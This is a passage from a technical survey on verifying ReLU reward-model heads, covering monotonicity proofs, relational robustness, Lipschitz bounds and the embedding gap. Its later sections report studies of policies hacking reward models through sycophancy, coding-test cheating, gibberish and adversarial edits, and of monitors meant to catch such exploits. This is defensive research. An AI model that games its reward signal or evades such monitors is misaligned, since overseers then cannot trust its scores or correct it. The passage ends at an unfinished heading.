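A ReLU network satisfies this definition on a box exactly when every region that overlaps the box has non-negative coefficients for the inputs in A. If z and z′ are two points in the box that the definition compares, the straight line from z to z′ passes through finitely many regions, and in each one the score changes by the sum of each coefficient times the step in its input. Steps in A are zero or positive and all other steps are zero, so the score can't fall if the coefficients for A are non-negative. If some region has a negative coefficient for an input in A, a small increase in that input inside the region lowers the score.

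The toy head isn't monotone in accuracy on the unit square, because the coefficient for accuracy is −1 in regions 110 and 111. It is monotone on the part of the square where length is at most 0.5, because unit 2 never switches on there.

### Searching for the most negative coefficient

In a head with one hidden layer, the coefficient of input j is the sum of vᵢwᵢⱼ over the units that are on. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use mixed-integer programming to find its lowest value over a box:

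minimize Σ vᵢwᵢⱼδᵢ
subject to wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≤ uᵢδᵢ and wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − δᵢ)

Here δᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of the unit's input. If the minimum is zero or more, the head is monotone in input j. For the toy head's accuracy input, the objective is 2 − 3δ₂ and the solver returns −1. If a solver runs out of time, its lower bound still proves monotonicity if that bound is zero or more.

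When a unit's input is exactly zero, the constraints allow either value of δᵢ, so the solver can falsely report a violation. For example, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x) and never decreases, but at x = 0 the solver may switch on only the second unit and report a slope of −1. The method remains sound because the constraints allow every activation pattern that occurs.

A much quicker test is to check only the signs of the products vᵢwᵢⱼ. If none is negative, no pattern can produce a negative coefficient. Many monotone networks fail this test, though. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the monotone inputs to the output have a negative product of weights. The toy head would also be monotone on the square despite a negative path if unit 2 had an output weight of −1.5 instead of −3, because the coefficient of accuracy would then be 2 or 0.5.

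Over its whole input space, a typical reward head produces every activation pattern, because this happens whenever the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent. One of those patterns activates exactly the units with negative products, so the head is monotone in coordinate j over the whole space only if all the products are non-negative. If each product were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a 1,024-unit head would meet this condition with probability 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. The mixed-integer search is useful only on a smaller set of hidden states, where some patterns don't occur.

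Liu and colleagues also check individual inputs. They fix one input and search for another that scores higher even though it is no higher in any monotone feature and equal in the rest. Starting from the toy response (1, 0.75), which scores 1.25, the search would find (0.75, 0.75), which scores 1.5. Plots that vary one feature at a time can miss such cases. The researchers tested a network that predicted reoffending from 13 features in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. Its output looked monotone when they varied each of the four relevant features separately, but changing several together revealed a violation.

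The checks took under four seconds on a 48-core computer for networks with 100 units in the first layer. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical with about 1,000 binary variables, roughly the number a 1,024-unit head would need if most of its units were unstable. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time. This can fail to certify a network that is monotone, because two decreasing pairs of layers can combine to give an increasing function.

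Their chest X-ray experiment most resembles a reward model. A pretrained image network supplied features to a smaller network that predicted disease, and the prediction had to rise with the patient's age and number of follow-up examinations. The certified network reached 66.3 percent accuracy, compared with 65.4 percent for the best competing method. But the experiment required monotonicity only in those two numbers from the patient's record, not in the image features.

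### Checking one region at a time

Xu and colleagues' program can do the same check by going through the regions in a box and reading the coefficients in each. They demonstrate it on a network with two inputs and 20 units, which has 91 regions in its input square. The output should always decrease as the horizontal input increases, and the program finds a region where it doesn't.

The walk can list every region that breaks the rule, while the mixed-integer search returns only the worst coefficient and one input where it occurs. The full list is more useful to someone repairing the head, but the walk must visit every region in the box to produce it.

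Monotonicity is also a standard test problem for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the first, some networks that estimate how many records a database query will return must give larger outputs for larger inputs. In the second, networks predict the remaining life of an aircraft part from 400 to 800 inputs, and the verifier checks monotone shifts of 5 to 20 percent around recorded data points.

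### What should a reward head be monotone in?

The inputs to these networks have physical meanings, so engineers know which way the output should move when an input increases, but hidden-state coordinates have no such agreed direction. If we negate coordinate 2,017 of every hidden state and the matching column of the head's weight matrix, every response keeps its score, but a head that was increasing in that coordinate is now decreasing in it. A proof of monotonicity in that coordinate would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of sign.

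We could check a direction u instead of a coordinate by replacing wᵢⱼ with wᵢ·u in the program above, but we would still need separate evidence that u represents what its name says. Attribute scores avoid part of this problem because a model learns them from ratings with stated meanings, such as helpfulness from 1 to 5.

### The structure of ArmoRM

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present ArmoRM, which computes its reward from attribute scores. Its backbone is an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model taken from an earlier reward model. They kept this backbone fixed and fitted 19 linear heads to ratings from eight datasets. Each head gives a score sₖ = wₖ·z, where z is the hidden state at the end of the response.

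A separate gating network weights the scores. It takes only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, passes it through three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and applies a softmax to produce non-negative weights αₖ(x) that sum to 1. The gate can therefore give safety a large weight for a dangerous request and a small one for a math problem.

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so a sum with non-negative weights would favor long responses. To counter this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple λₖ of the verbosity score s_v from each score. They choose λₖ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a set of rated responses. The reward is

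R = Σ αₖ(x)(sₖ − λₖs_v) = [Σ αₖ(x)(wₖ − λₖw_v)]·z

The backbone processes tokens from left to right, so the response can't affect the gate, and all responses to one prompt share the vector in brackets. For a fixed prompt, R is therefore linear in z, so the margin formula for linear heads applies even though the model contains thousands of ReLU units.

Collecting the terms for each attribute also settles monotonicity. The coefficient of every score except verbosity is αₖ(x), which is never negative. ArmoRM is therefore monotone in those 18 scores for every prompt, without any search. The coefficient of verbosity is

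α_v(x) − Σ αₖ(x)λₖ

The sum is a weighted average of the λ values, and the coefficient is negative whenever that average exceeds the gate's weight on verbosity. Take a made-up model with three attributes:

| Attribute | Gate weight α | Correction λ | α × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Setting λ to 1 for verbosity removes that score's own term. The verbosity coefficient is 0.1 − 0.46 = −0.36, so raising verbosity by one point lowers the reward by 0.36 if helpfulness and safety stay the same.

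The coefficient may be zero or negative for every prompt. This is guaranteed if λ is at least 1 for verbosity and at least 0 for every other attribute, however the gate weights the attributes. Anyone with the model's parameters could check this condition by reading the 19 values of λ. A negative λ, for an attribute that falls as responses get wordier, would allow a positive coefficient on prompts where the gate gives that attribute most of the weight.

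The negative coefficient is intentional. Wordier responses tend to get higher scores for other attributes, and the correction is meant to cancel that advantage. But it cancels the advantage only on average across UltraFeedback, and a policy may write responses with a different mix of scores. Zero rank correlation for each score also doesn't guarantee zero correlation for their weighted sum.

Nadaf found a similar sign by experiment, using directions taken from contrasting examples. Adding the verbosity direction to ArmoRM's internal state lowered the reward, while adding each of the other five raised it. In Skywork's model, which has an ordinary linear head, adding the verbosity direction raised the reward.

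A verifier is necessary for the gate only when checking claims about the weights it assigns. For example, a developer might want safety to receive most of the weight for every prompt state in some box. The softmax's 19 inputs are piecewise-linear functions of the prompt state, though the softmax itself isn't piecewise linear. If the safety input exceeds each of the other 18 by at least 3, safety's weight is at least 1 / (1 + 18e⁻³), or about 0.53. A ReLU verifier can check those 18 linear inequalities.

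### Are good preferences monotone?

For some attributes, monotonicity is hard to dispute. If two responses differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one should get the higher reward. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about university admissions, where it seems unfair to pick one student over an otherwise identical student with a higher test score.

Other attributes should not always raise or always lower the reward. A response can be too short or too long. More caution helps with a dangerous request, but a policy that refuses everything is useless, as the *Pragma-VL* experiment showed. Confidence is good when an answer is correct but harmful when it is wrong. A specification can handle some of these cases by splitting the input set. For example, it might require the reward to rise with length up to a limit and then fall, or to rise with confidence only where accuracy is high.

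Even where the direction is clear, monotonicity is a weak requirement. It doesn't limit how much safety a response can lose for a small gain in helpfulness and still earn a higher reward. It also applies to attribute scores, which may be wrong. In ArmoRM, inflating the helpfulness score without making the response more helpful never lowers the reward if the other scores stay the same, and a proof of monotonicity would only confirm this.

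### Properties that need two copies of the head

Many questions about preferences involve two hidden states and can't be answered just by checking signs. Adding the same vector to both hidden states never changes a linear head's preference, but it can change a ReLU head's. At length 0.5, the toy head gives 1.8 to a response with accuracy 0.9 and 1.4 to one with accuracy 0.7. If both lengths increase to 0.75, the scores become 1.35 and 1.40, so the less accurate response scores higher.

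A property that compares a network's outputs on two or more inputs is called relational. Bounding each output separately may not be enough to prove such a property. For example, suppose two responses have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and the same length, which can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. The first scores between 1.3 and 1.5, and the second between 1.4 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, but the second response scores exactly 0.1 higher at every shared length. To prove this, a verifier needs two copies of the head and a constraint that sets their length inputs equal.

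Global robustness is a relational property. For given ε and δ, a reward head is globally robust on a box if any two hidden states in the box that differ by at most ε in each coordinate have scores that differ by at most δ. If the hidden states of two responses each move by at most ε in each coordinate and stay in the box, the margin between their scores shrinks by at most 2δ. A single proof of global robustness therefore shows that every preference in the box with a margin above 2δ still holds after such moves.

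Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe an earlier program, RaVeN, that bounds the difference between the two copies at each unit. If the inputs to the two copies of a ReLU differ by Δs, their outputs differ by some Δq between 0 and Δs. When Δs can range from l < 0 to u > 0, RaVeN uses two straight lines:

l(u − Δs) / (u − l) ≤ Δq ≤ u(Δs − l) / (u − l)

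For the toy head with ε = 0.1, separate bounds on the two copies allow a difference of 2, the full range of the reward. Interval arithmetic on the differences lowers the bound to 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.2. The two lines give 0.6, which is exact because the scores at (0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.9) are 1.0 and 1.6. Each response's score can therefore change by at most 0.6, so a preference with a margin above 1.2 cannot flip. Few pairs have margins this large when rewards run from 0 to 2.

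### SABRE and its results

In larger networks these bounds are often too loose. SABRE, the program that Fukuda and colleagues built, adds branch and bound. It splits on whether Δs is positive or negative, whereas ordinary branch and bound would split on whether a unit is on or off in one copy. Splitting on the sign of Δs removes the part of RaVeN's bound where Δs and Δq have opposite signs. In a small example, this narrowed the output difference to between −0.067 and 0.15, compared with between −0.15 and 0.15 when splitting a single unit.

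Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. The table shows how many RaVeN solved and how many more each kind of splitting solved. For single-unit splits, they tried two versions, and the table shows results for the one that did better overall.

| Networks | Units | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by single-unit splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
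| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 98 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39 percent, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. Single-unit splits did better on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two inputs were very close together. At ε = 1/256 they solved 16 problems to SABRE's 5, but at 3/256 they solved 4 to SABRE's 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 results to the larger number of unstable units in that network.

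Perturbing more inputs also made the problems harder. In a separate test on 45 problems, increasing the number of perturbed inputs eightfold raised the average number of unstable units from 17 to 406 out of 2,068 and reduced the number of problems SABRE solved from 41 to 24. A hidden state with thousands of coordinates that can all vary would be at the hard end of this range.

The "global" checks here are also limited to a box of inputs. For ACAS Xu, the box covers the network's intended operating range, but for images it extends at most 12/256 of the pixel scale from one starting image. SABRE is also incomplete, because fixing the sign of Δs establishes only that Δq lies between 0 and Δs. It can therefore split on the sign of every difference and still not reach an answer. A complete check of two copies of the network must determine the state of each unstable unit in both, which can double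 the number of binary variables.

### Stating the property in VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifiers need a common format for such questions. VNN-LIB, the usual one, originally allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by merging two copies into one larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one people run. Version 2.0 lets a query declare the same network twice. After a line with the version number, a query about accuracy in the toy head could read:

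```
(declare-network head
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output R float32 [1]))
(declare-network head2
  (equal-to head)
  (declare-input Y float32 [2])
  (declare-output S float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= Y[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] Y[0]))
(assert (== X[1] Y[1]))
(assert (> R[0] S[0]))
```

The assertions describe a violation, where two responses have equal length and the second is at least as accurate but scores lower. The answer is SAT, with X = (0.8, 0.75) and Y = (1, 0.75) as one counterexample. To state global robustness, a user would replace the last three assertions with limits on the differences between the inputs and between the scores.

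Two other features suit reward models. The keyword *isomorphic-to* declares a network with the same structure as another but different weights, so a verifier could check whether retraining a head reverses any preference in a given box. The keyword *declare-hidden* names a value inside a network, such as the hidden state between the backbone and the head, so that a query can constrain it.

Verifiers have begun to support the format. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version and that the tools could read most of them. When a tool couldn't parse something, it fell back on the older format.

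## Bounding high rewards and looking for exploitable regions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to get high scores, so the policy may find any spike in the reward. A spike can mean a high maximum, a steep slope or a high score for a bad response. The maximum and the slope are properties of the network, and a user can specify them exactly. But whether a response is bad depends on a standard of quality that is not in the network.

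The toy head shows the difference between a high reward and an undeserved one. Its maximum on the unit square is 2, which it rightly gives to responses with perfect accuracy and a length of at most 0.5. A response with no accuracy and the full length of 1 scores only 0.8, but that is higher than the 0.6 for a response with accuracy 0.3 and length 0.5. A policy could exploit this fault without coming near the maximum.

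### Queries about the maximum and the slope

To bound the maximum, a verifier looks for the smallest number c such that g(z) ≤ c for every z in the input set Z. It can more easily check whether any z in Z scores above a threshold T, such as the highest score the head gave in training. Scores for different prompts have no common zero point, so T should be relative to the prompt, and could be the score of a reference response plus the largest gap seen in training. The reference score is a constant, so the query needs only one copy of the head.

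Suppose the toy head's training responses all had accuracy and length between 0 and 0.8. The highest score among them could be 1.6. A search of the unit square for scores above 1.6 might return (1, 0.5), which scores 2 and is more accurate than any training response. If the search allows lengths up to 10, it might return (0, 10), which scores 11.3 and has zero accuracy. Both points violate the same specification, and someone has to inspect them to see that only the second is a fault.

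The usual measure of steepness is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest value of |g(z) − g(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖ over distinct points z and z′ in Z. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) relates it to the largest gradient in Z. When ‖z − z′‖ measures the largest change in any coordinate, a gradient's size is the sum of its absolute entries. These sums are 2, 4, 6 and 2 in the toy head's four regions in the square, so the constant is 6. Moving each input by up to 0.1 can therefore change the reward by at most 0.6, the same limit that RaVeN's bounds gave.

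Their program, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming to find the constant. It works like Liu and colleagues' monotonicity check, except that the solver maximizes the size of the whole gradient instead of minimizing one coefficient. False slopes can again appear where a unit's input is exactly zero, but Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights avoids this problem.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai et al., 2023) computes upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices, and adds a test that can confirm when a bound is exact. The calculation is intractable with hundreds of ReLU units, so the method first builds a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. This reduction is easy for a head with one hidden layer, because units that stay off throughout the box can be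 removed and units that stay on can be merged into one linear term.

A steep slope is sometimes appropriate. Changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one, and if the hidden states of the two solutions are close together, a good head needs a steep slope to give them very different rewards.

### Growth far from the data

The toy head's score of 11.3 is not the limit. With accuracy at 0, every unit of length beyond 1.5 adds another point. In any head with one hidden layer, a point that keeps moving in a fixed direction u eventually stops crossing boundaries, and the reward then changes at the constant rate

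s(u) = Σ vᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·u)

For the toy head, the rate s(u) is 1 for more length, −1 for more accuracy, and 4 for the direction (−1, 1). The biases can shift the reward by at most a fixed amount, so a head's reward has no upper limit exactly when s(u) is positive for some direction u. If the rows of W are linearly independent, each unit has a direction that activates it and no other unit. A single positive output weight then makes the reward unbounded.

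*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for classifiers. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100 percent. The scaled input eventually stays in one linear region, where each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score grows fastest ends up with nearly all the confidence. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region.

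The Bradley–Terry formula turns reward gaps into probabilities in the same way. It would give the response at (0, 10) a 99.99 percent probability of beating one that scores 2. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored points, avoid such confidence far from the data, where they give every class nearly the same probability.

*Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) gives a test for whether a region is bounded. A region defined by the inequalities Ax ≤ b is bounded exactly when x = 0 is the only solution of Ax = 0 and some vector y, with every entry at least 1, satisfies Aᵀy = 0. Region 101 of the toy head, a triangle, meets both conditions with y = (1, 1, 1). No region can meet them if the network has fewer units than inputs, so every region of a 1,024-unit head on a 4,096-number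 hidden state is unbounded. The reward need not grow in every unbounded region, and in region 000 of the toy head it is 0 throughout.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. A final RMSNorm step similarly bounds the length of a hidden state, so no text can make the reward arbitrarily large. The description of Z given to a verifier must include this bound.

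### Do hacked responses stand apart?

A score within those limits can still be undeserved. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that gibberish could outscore GPT-5's reference answers on a top-ranked reward model, although random tokens scored far below those answers. Unfamiliar text does not always get a high reward, so detecting it is not the same as detecting exploits.

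Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, looked for a link between the two in InfoRM, a reward model they designed. InfoRM compresses each response into an internal vector s, and its training penalizes information in s that does not help predict preferences. They measured how far s lies from the vectors of responses written before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

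D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ is the average of the earlier vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. A step counts for more in a direction where the earlier vectors varied little. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25, a step of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second.

GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, or padded and repetitive. These responses had much larger distances than the others across four language models and 15 datasets. Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. On harmlessness prompts, the resulting Llama2-7B policy won 39 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with InfoRM alone and lost 16 percent. On helpfulness prompts, it won 28 percent and lost 24 percent.

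An ordinary reward model's outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate hacking, so a developer can't assume that distances between an existing model's hidden states will reveal exploits.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) found a signal of reward hacking in standard reward models by training a detector on examples. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor takes the hidden state that enters the reward head and learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from responses people preferred. Some high-scoring Hacker responses may be good, so the training examples favor those that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does.

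Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similar high rewards. Its estimate that a response was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The hidden states evidently contain information about hacking, even if distance alone doesn't extract it.

They then multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate. With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate of sycophancy (giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer) from 67.6 to 36.4 percent and the rate of cheating on coding tests from 56.9 to 18.4 percent. The multiplication works only for positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero raises it.

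The Auditor's accuracy is less clear. Its AUC for ranking genuine responses above exploits averaged 0.82 across three kinds of hacking. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4 to 9 percent, which would imply a higher AUC on the same responses, so the figures must come from different tests.

The Auditor also performs worse on exploits it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When cheating on code was either the training exploit or the test exploit, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The Auditor might therefore miss a policy that discovers a new kind of exploit.

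If the Auditor used ReLU units, a verifier could search Z for high-reward states that the Auditor might wrongly accept. These are hidden states that score above T while the Auditor's estimate exceeds 0.9. The condition on the estimate is linear in the Auditor's output before the sigmoid, which must exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. A proof that Z contains no such state would cap the reward at T for every response in Z that the Auditor accepts with an estimate above 0.9, though some of those responses could still be bad.

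### Activation patterns as an alarm

A ReLU head's activation pattern is another possible signal, and obtaining it takes almost no extra computation. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that uses these patterns to flag suspicious inputs to classifiers. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images and every pattern that differs from one of them in only a few units. It flags an input whose pattern is outside this "comfort zone".

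On a wide reward head, such an alarm could go off constantly. In Sudjianto and colleagues' credit network, nearly every applicant had a different pattern, so most new applicants would probably have had new patterns. If the units of a 1,024-unit head switched independently like fair coins, two responses would differ in about 512 of them. Real patterns probably overlap more, but the comfort zone might still have to be very wide to include ordinary new responses.

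The alarm could also miss an input with a very high reward, because a pattern shows which units are active but not how large their outputs are. In the toy head, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 10) both have pattern 111, but the first scores 1.3 and the second 11.2.

*ReAct* (2021) uses the outputs themselves. It found that unfamiliar images can produce markedly different unit activations from familiar ones, and it caps activations at a limit. The same cap would put an upper bound on a ReLU head's reward. Capping each unit's output at 1 in the toy head would change nothing on the unit square but would lower the score at (0, 10) from 11.3 to 1. The capped head would still be piecewise linear. *ReAct* tested capping on image classifiers, so its effect on a reward model's accuracy is unknown.

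Boxes also limit the size of activations. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses them to detect unfamiliar inputs and relates each box to the activation patterns possible inside it. A box may allow patterns that none of the data grouped in it had, which is a reason to verify the whole box. If a verifier proves that g(z) ≤ T throughout a set of boxes, and a monitor rejects every response whose hidden state falls outside them, then no accepted response can score above T, even if a policy has learned to exploit the reward model. However, the monitor might reject many good responses, and bad responses inside the boxes could still receive undeserved scores up to T.

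### Adversarial training compared with proof

Adversarial training searches for responses that fool the reward model and then retrains the model on them. In Adv-RM, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, a policy learns to attack a target model R₁ with help from a second reward model R₂. If a response scores above the average for ordinary responses on R₁, the policy earns

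R₁ − λR₂

with λ between 8 and 12. It therefore looks for responses that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly dislikes, which makes R₂ a substitute for the missing standard of quality.

Human judges confirmed 79 to 100 percent of the attacks on three leading reward models, meaning they preferred the response the reward model had scored lower. Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training, but the total computation tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

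Adv-RM misses responses that both reward models overrate. Disagreement between the two models was also informative only in extreme cases. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 for adversarial responses and −0.05 for ordinary ones.

A reward model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against several kinds of attack in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Three of the attacks edit a rejected response, in up to 512 steps, until it outscores the preferred one. One changes characters and words, another swaps tokens using the reward model's gradients, and the third substitutes words predicted by a language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates in percent.

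| Trained against | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 | 63.3 |
| character and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 | 63.0 |
| gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 | 63.2 |
| inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| several attacks combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

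The combined training reduced accuracy only slightly and made attacks harder. Gradient-guided attacks, for instance, needed an average of 272 steps instead of 94. But most of the editing attacks still succeeded eventually, and Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made the models fully robust to any attack. Some of the successes may not be errors, because hundreds of plausible word swaps could turn a rejected response into a better one. In reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter model, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with the more robust reward model in 46 percent of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 40 to 43 percent.

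In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, steers one language model towards good responses that score low and another towards bad responses that score high. Retraining on these examples, which added about 10 percent to the data, reduced the damage from most of the text changes they tested, such as padding and misspellings. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on another. They do not claim universal robustness, since generating every possible failure as text may be intractable. They suggest that guarantees would require methods that work on the model's internal space.

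Verifying the reward head is one such method. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has found. Adversarial training can't guarantee that, but it works with actual text and can use human judgments of quality, which are hard to write as a specification.

After retraining a reward model against a known exploit, a developer could draw a small box around the exploit's hidden state and prove that every point in the box scores below a good reference response. Under Adv-RM, the proof would not apply to the next round's model, because Adv-RM trains a new reward model in each round and so changes the hidden states. If the developer retrained only the head, the hidden states would stay the same, and the verifier could check each new head on the same boxes.

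## From points in hidden-state space to real text

A verifier treats all the vectors in its input set alike, but only some of them are hidden states of real text. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length can read only finitely many texts, so their hidden states are isolated points. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch between a geometric set and the sentences it is meant to represent the "embedding gap".

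Because of this gap, a counterexample may not correspond to any text. If the toy head's inputs are two coordinates of a hidden state, two paraphrases of a response might land at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8) and score 1.0 and 1.2. The smallest box around them also contains (0.9, 0.4), which scores 1.8. If the specification forbids scores above 1.7, the verifier will report a violation, even if no paraphrase lands near that point.

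The gap also limits proofs, since a proof covers a text only if the text's hidden state lies in the set. We can check this for an existing response by running the backbone, but then we could also run the head and get the score. A proof is most useful for responses that nobody has scored, and applying it to them requires knowing in advance where the backbone will put their hidden states. The cap from RMSNorm avoids this problem because it holds for every text.

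### Proofs about sentence embeddings

Casadio and colleagues verified two small ReLU classifiers, which are the closest tested case to a reward head. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other medical questions. Sentence-BERT, a transformer with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into a vector. Each classifier has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units.

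They drew a region around the embedding of each training sentence in the target class, 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical ones. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the correct label to every vector in the region. The simplest regions were cubes (ℓ∞ balls) extending ε from the embedding in both directions along each axis. For the other regions, they made several edited versions of the sentence, embedded them all, rotated the axes to get a tighter fit, and took the smallest box containing the embeddings. The edits included typos, changed words and rewrites by the language model Polyjuice.

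They measured verifiability, the percentage of regions that the verifier proves, and generalisability, the percentage of newly edited sentences whose vectors fall inside some region. ERAN is a verifier that uses abstraction.

| Regions | Questions | Proved by ERAN, % | Proved by Marabou, % | Generalisability, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | robot | 88.67 | not reported | 1.95 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | medical | 97.86 | not reported | 0.09 |
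| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | robot | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | medical | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Boxes around word edits | robot | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | medical | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |
| One box around most of the class | robot | 0.00 | not reported | 50.91 |
| One box around most of the class | medical | 0.00 | not reported | 37.13 |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no other sentences. Making ε ten times larger multiplies a cube's volume by 10³⁰, which brings in many more sentences but also many more vectors that the classifier gets wrong. Boxes around edited sentences do better than cubes of similar volume because they are wide only in the directions that the edits moved the sentence.

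ERAN did best on the Polyjuice rewrites of medical questions, where it verified 50.09 percent of the edit boxes. Marabou did best on medical questions with repeated characters, where it verified 66.83 percent. On robot questions, their best results were only 2.63 and 11.69 percent, respectively. Since Marabou is complete, each box it failed to verify either contains a vector that the classifier gets wrong or took too long to check.

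Adversarial training, here training the classifier on the worst vectors in each region, raised Marabou's best results to 45.87 percent for robot questions and 83.48 percent for medical ones. Test accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. α,β-CROWN proved 88.41 percent of the Polyjuice boxes, while Marabou proved 82.24 percent. Simply adding the edited sentences to the training data made most regions harder to prove.

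The generalisability figures in the table count every region, including those that no verifier proved. A later experiment counted only proved boxes, which contained up to 21.65 percent of the edited robot questions and 70.6 percent of the medical ones. These figures are close to the percentages of boxes that Marabou proved, 21.89 and 73.47, which suggests that the test sentences were largely the ones used to build the boxes. In both experiments, the test sentences were edits of the training sentences, so neither measures how often a newly written question would fall inside a proved region.

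### When the proof covers the wrong sentence

A region can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. For example, "You a chump" fell inside a verified box of questions about being a robot, so the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it as one of those questions. In a reward model, a box built around good responses might contain a bad one, and a proof that everything in the box scores highly would apply to that response too.

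Embedding errors were rare, affecting at most 3 of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09 percent. But Marabou had proved only about 744 of those boxes, so the rate among proved boxes was closer to 0.4 percent. The test also could not detect errors involving sentences outside its own collection.

The edits were less reliable. Two people checked 50 robot-dataset sentences that the language model Vicuna had rephrased. One judged that 78 percent still had the correct label, and the other judged that 70 percent did. A bad paraphrase stretches the box towards sentences with a different meaning. Discarding paraphrases whose vectors were far from the original sentence's vector slightly improved both verifiability and generalisability, but this filter relies on the same embedding whose quality is in doubt.

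### What carries over to a reward head

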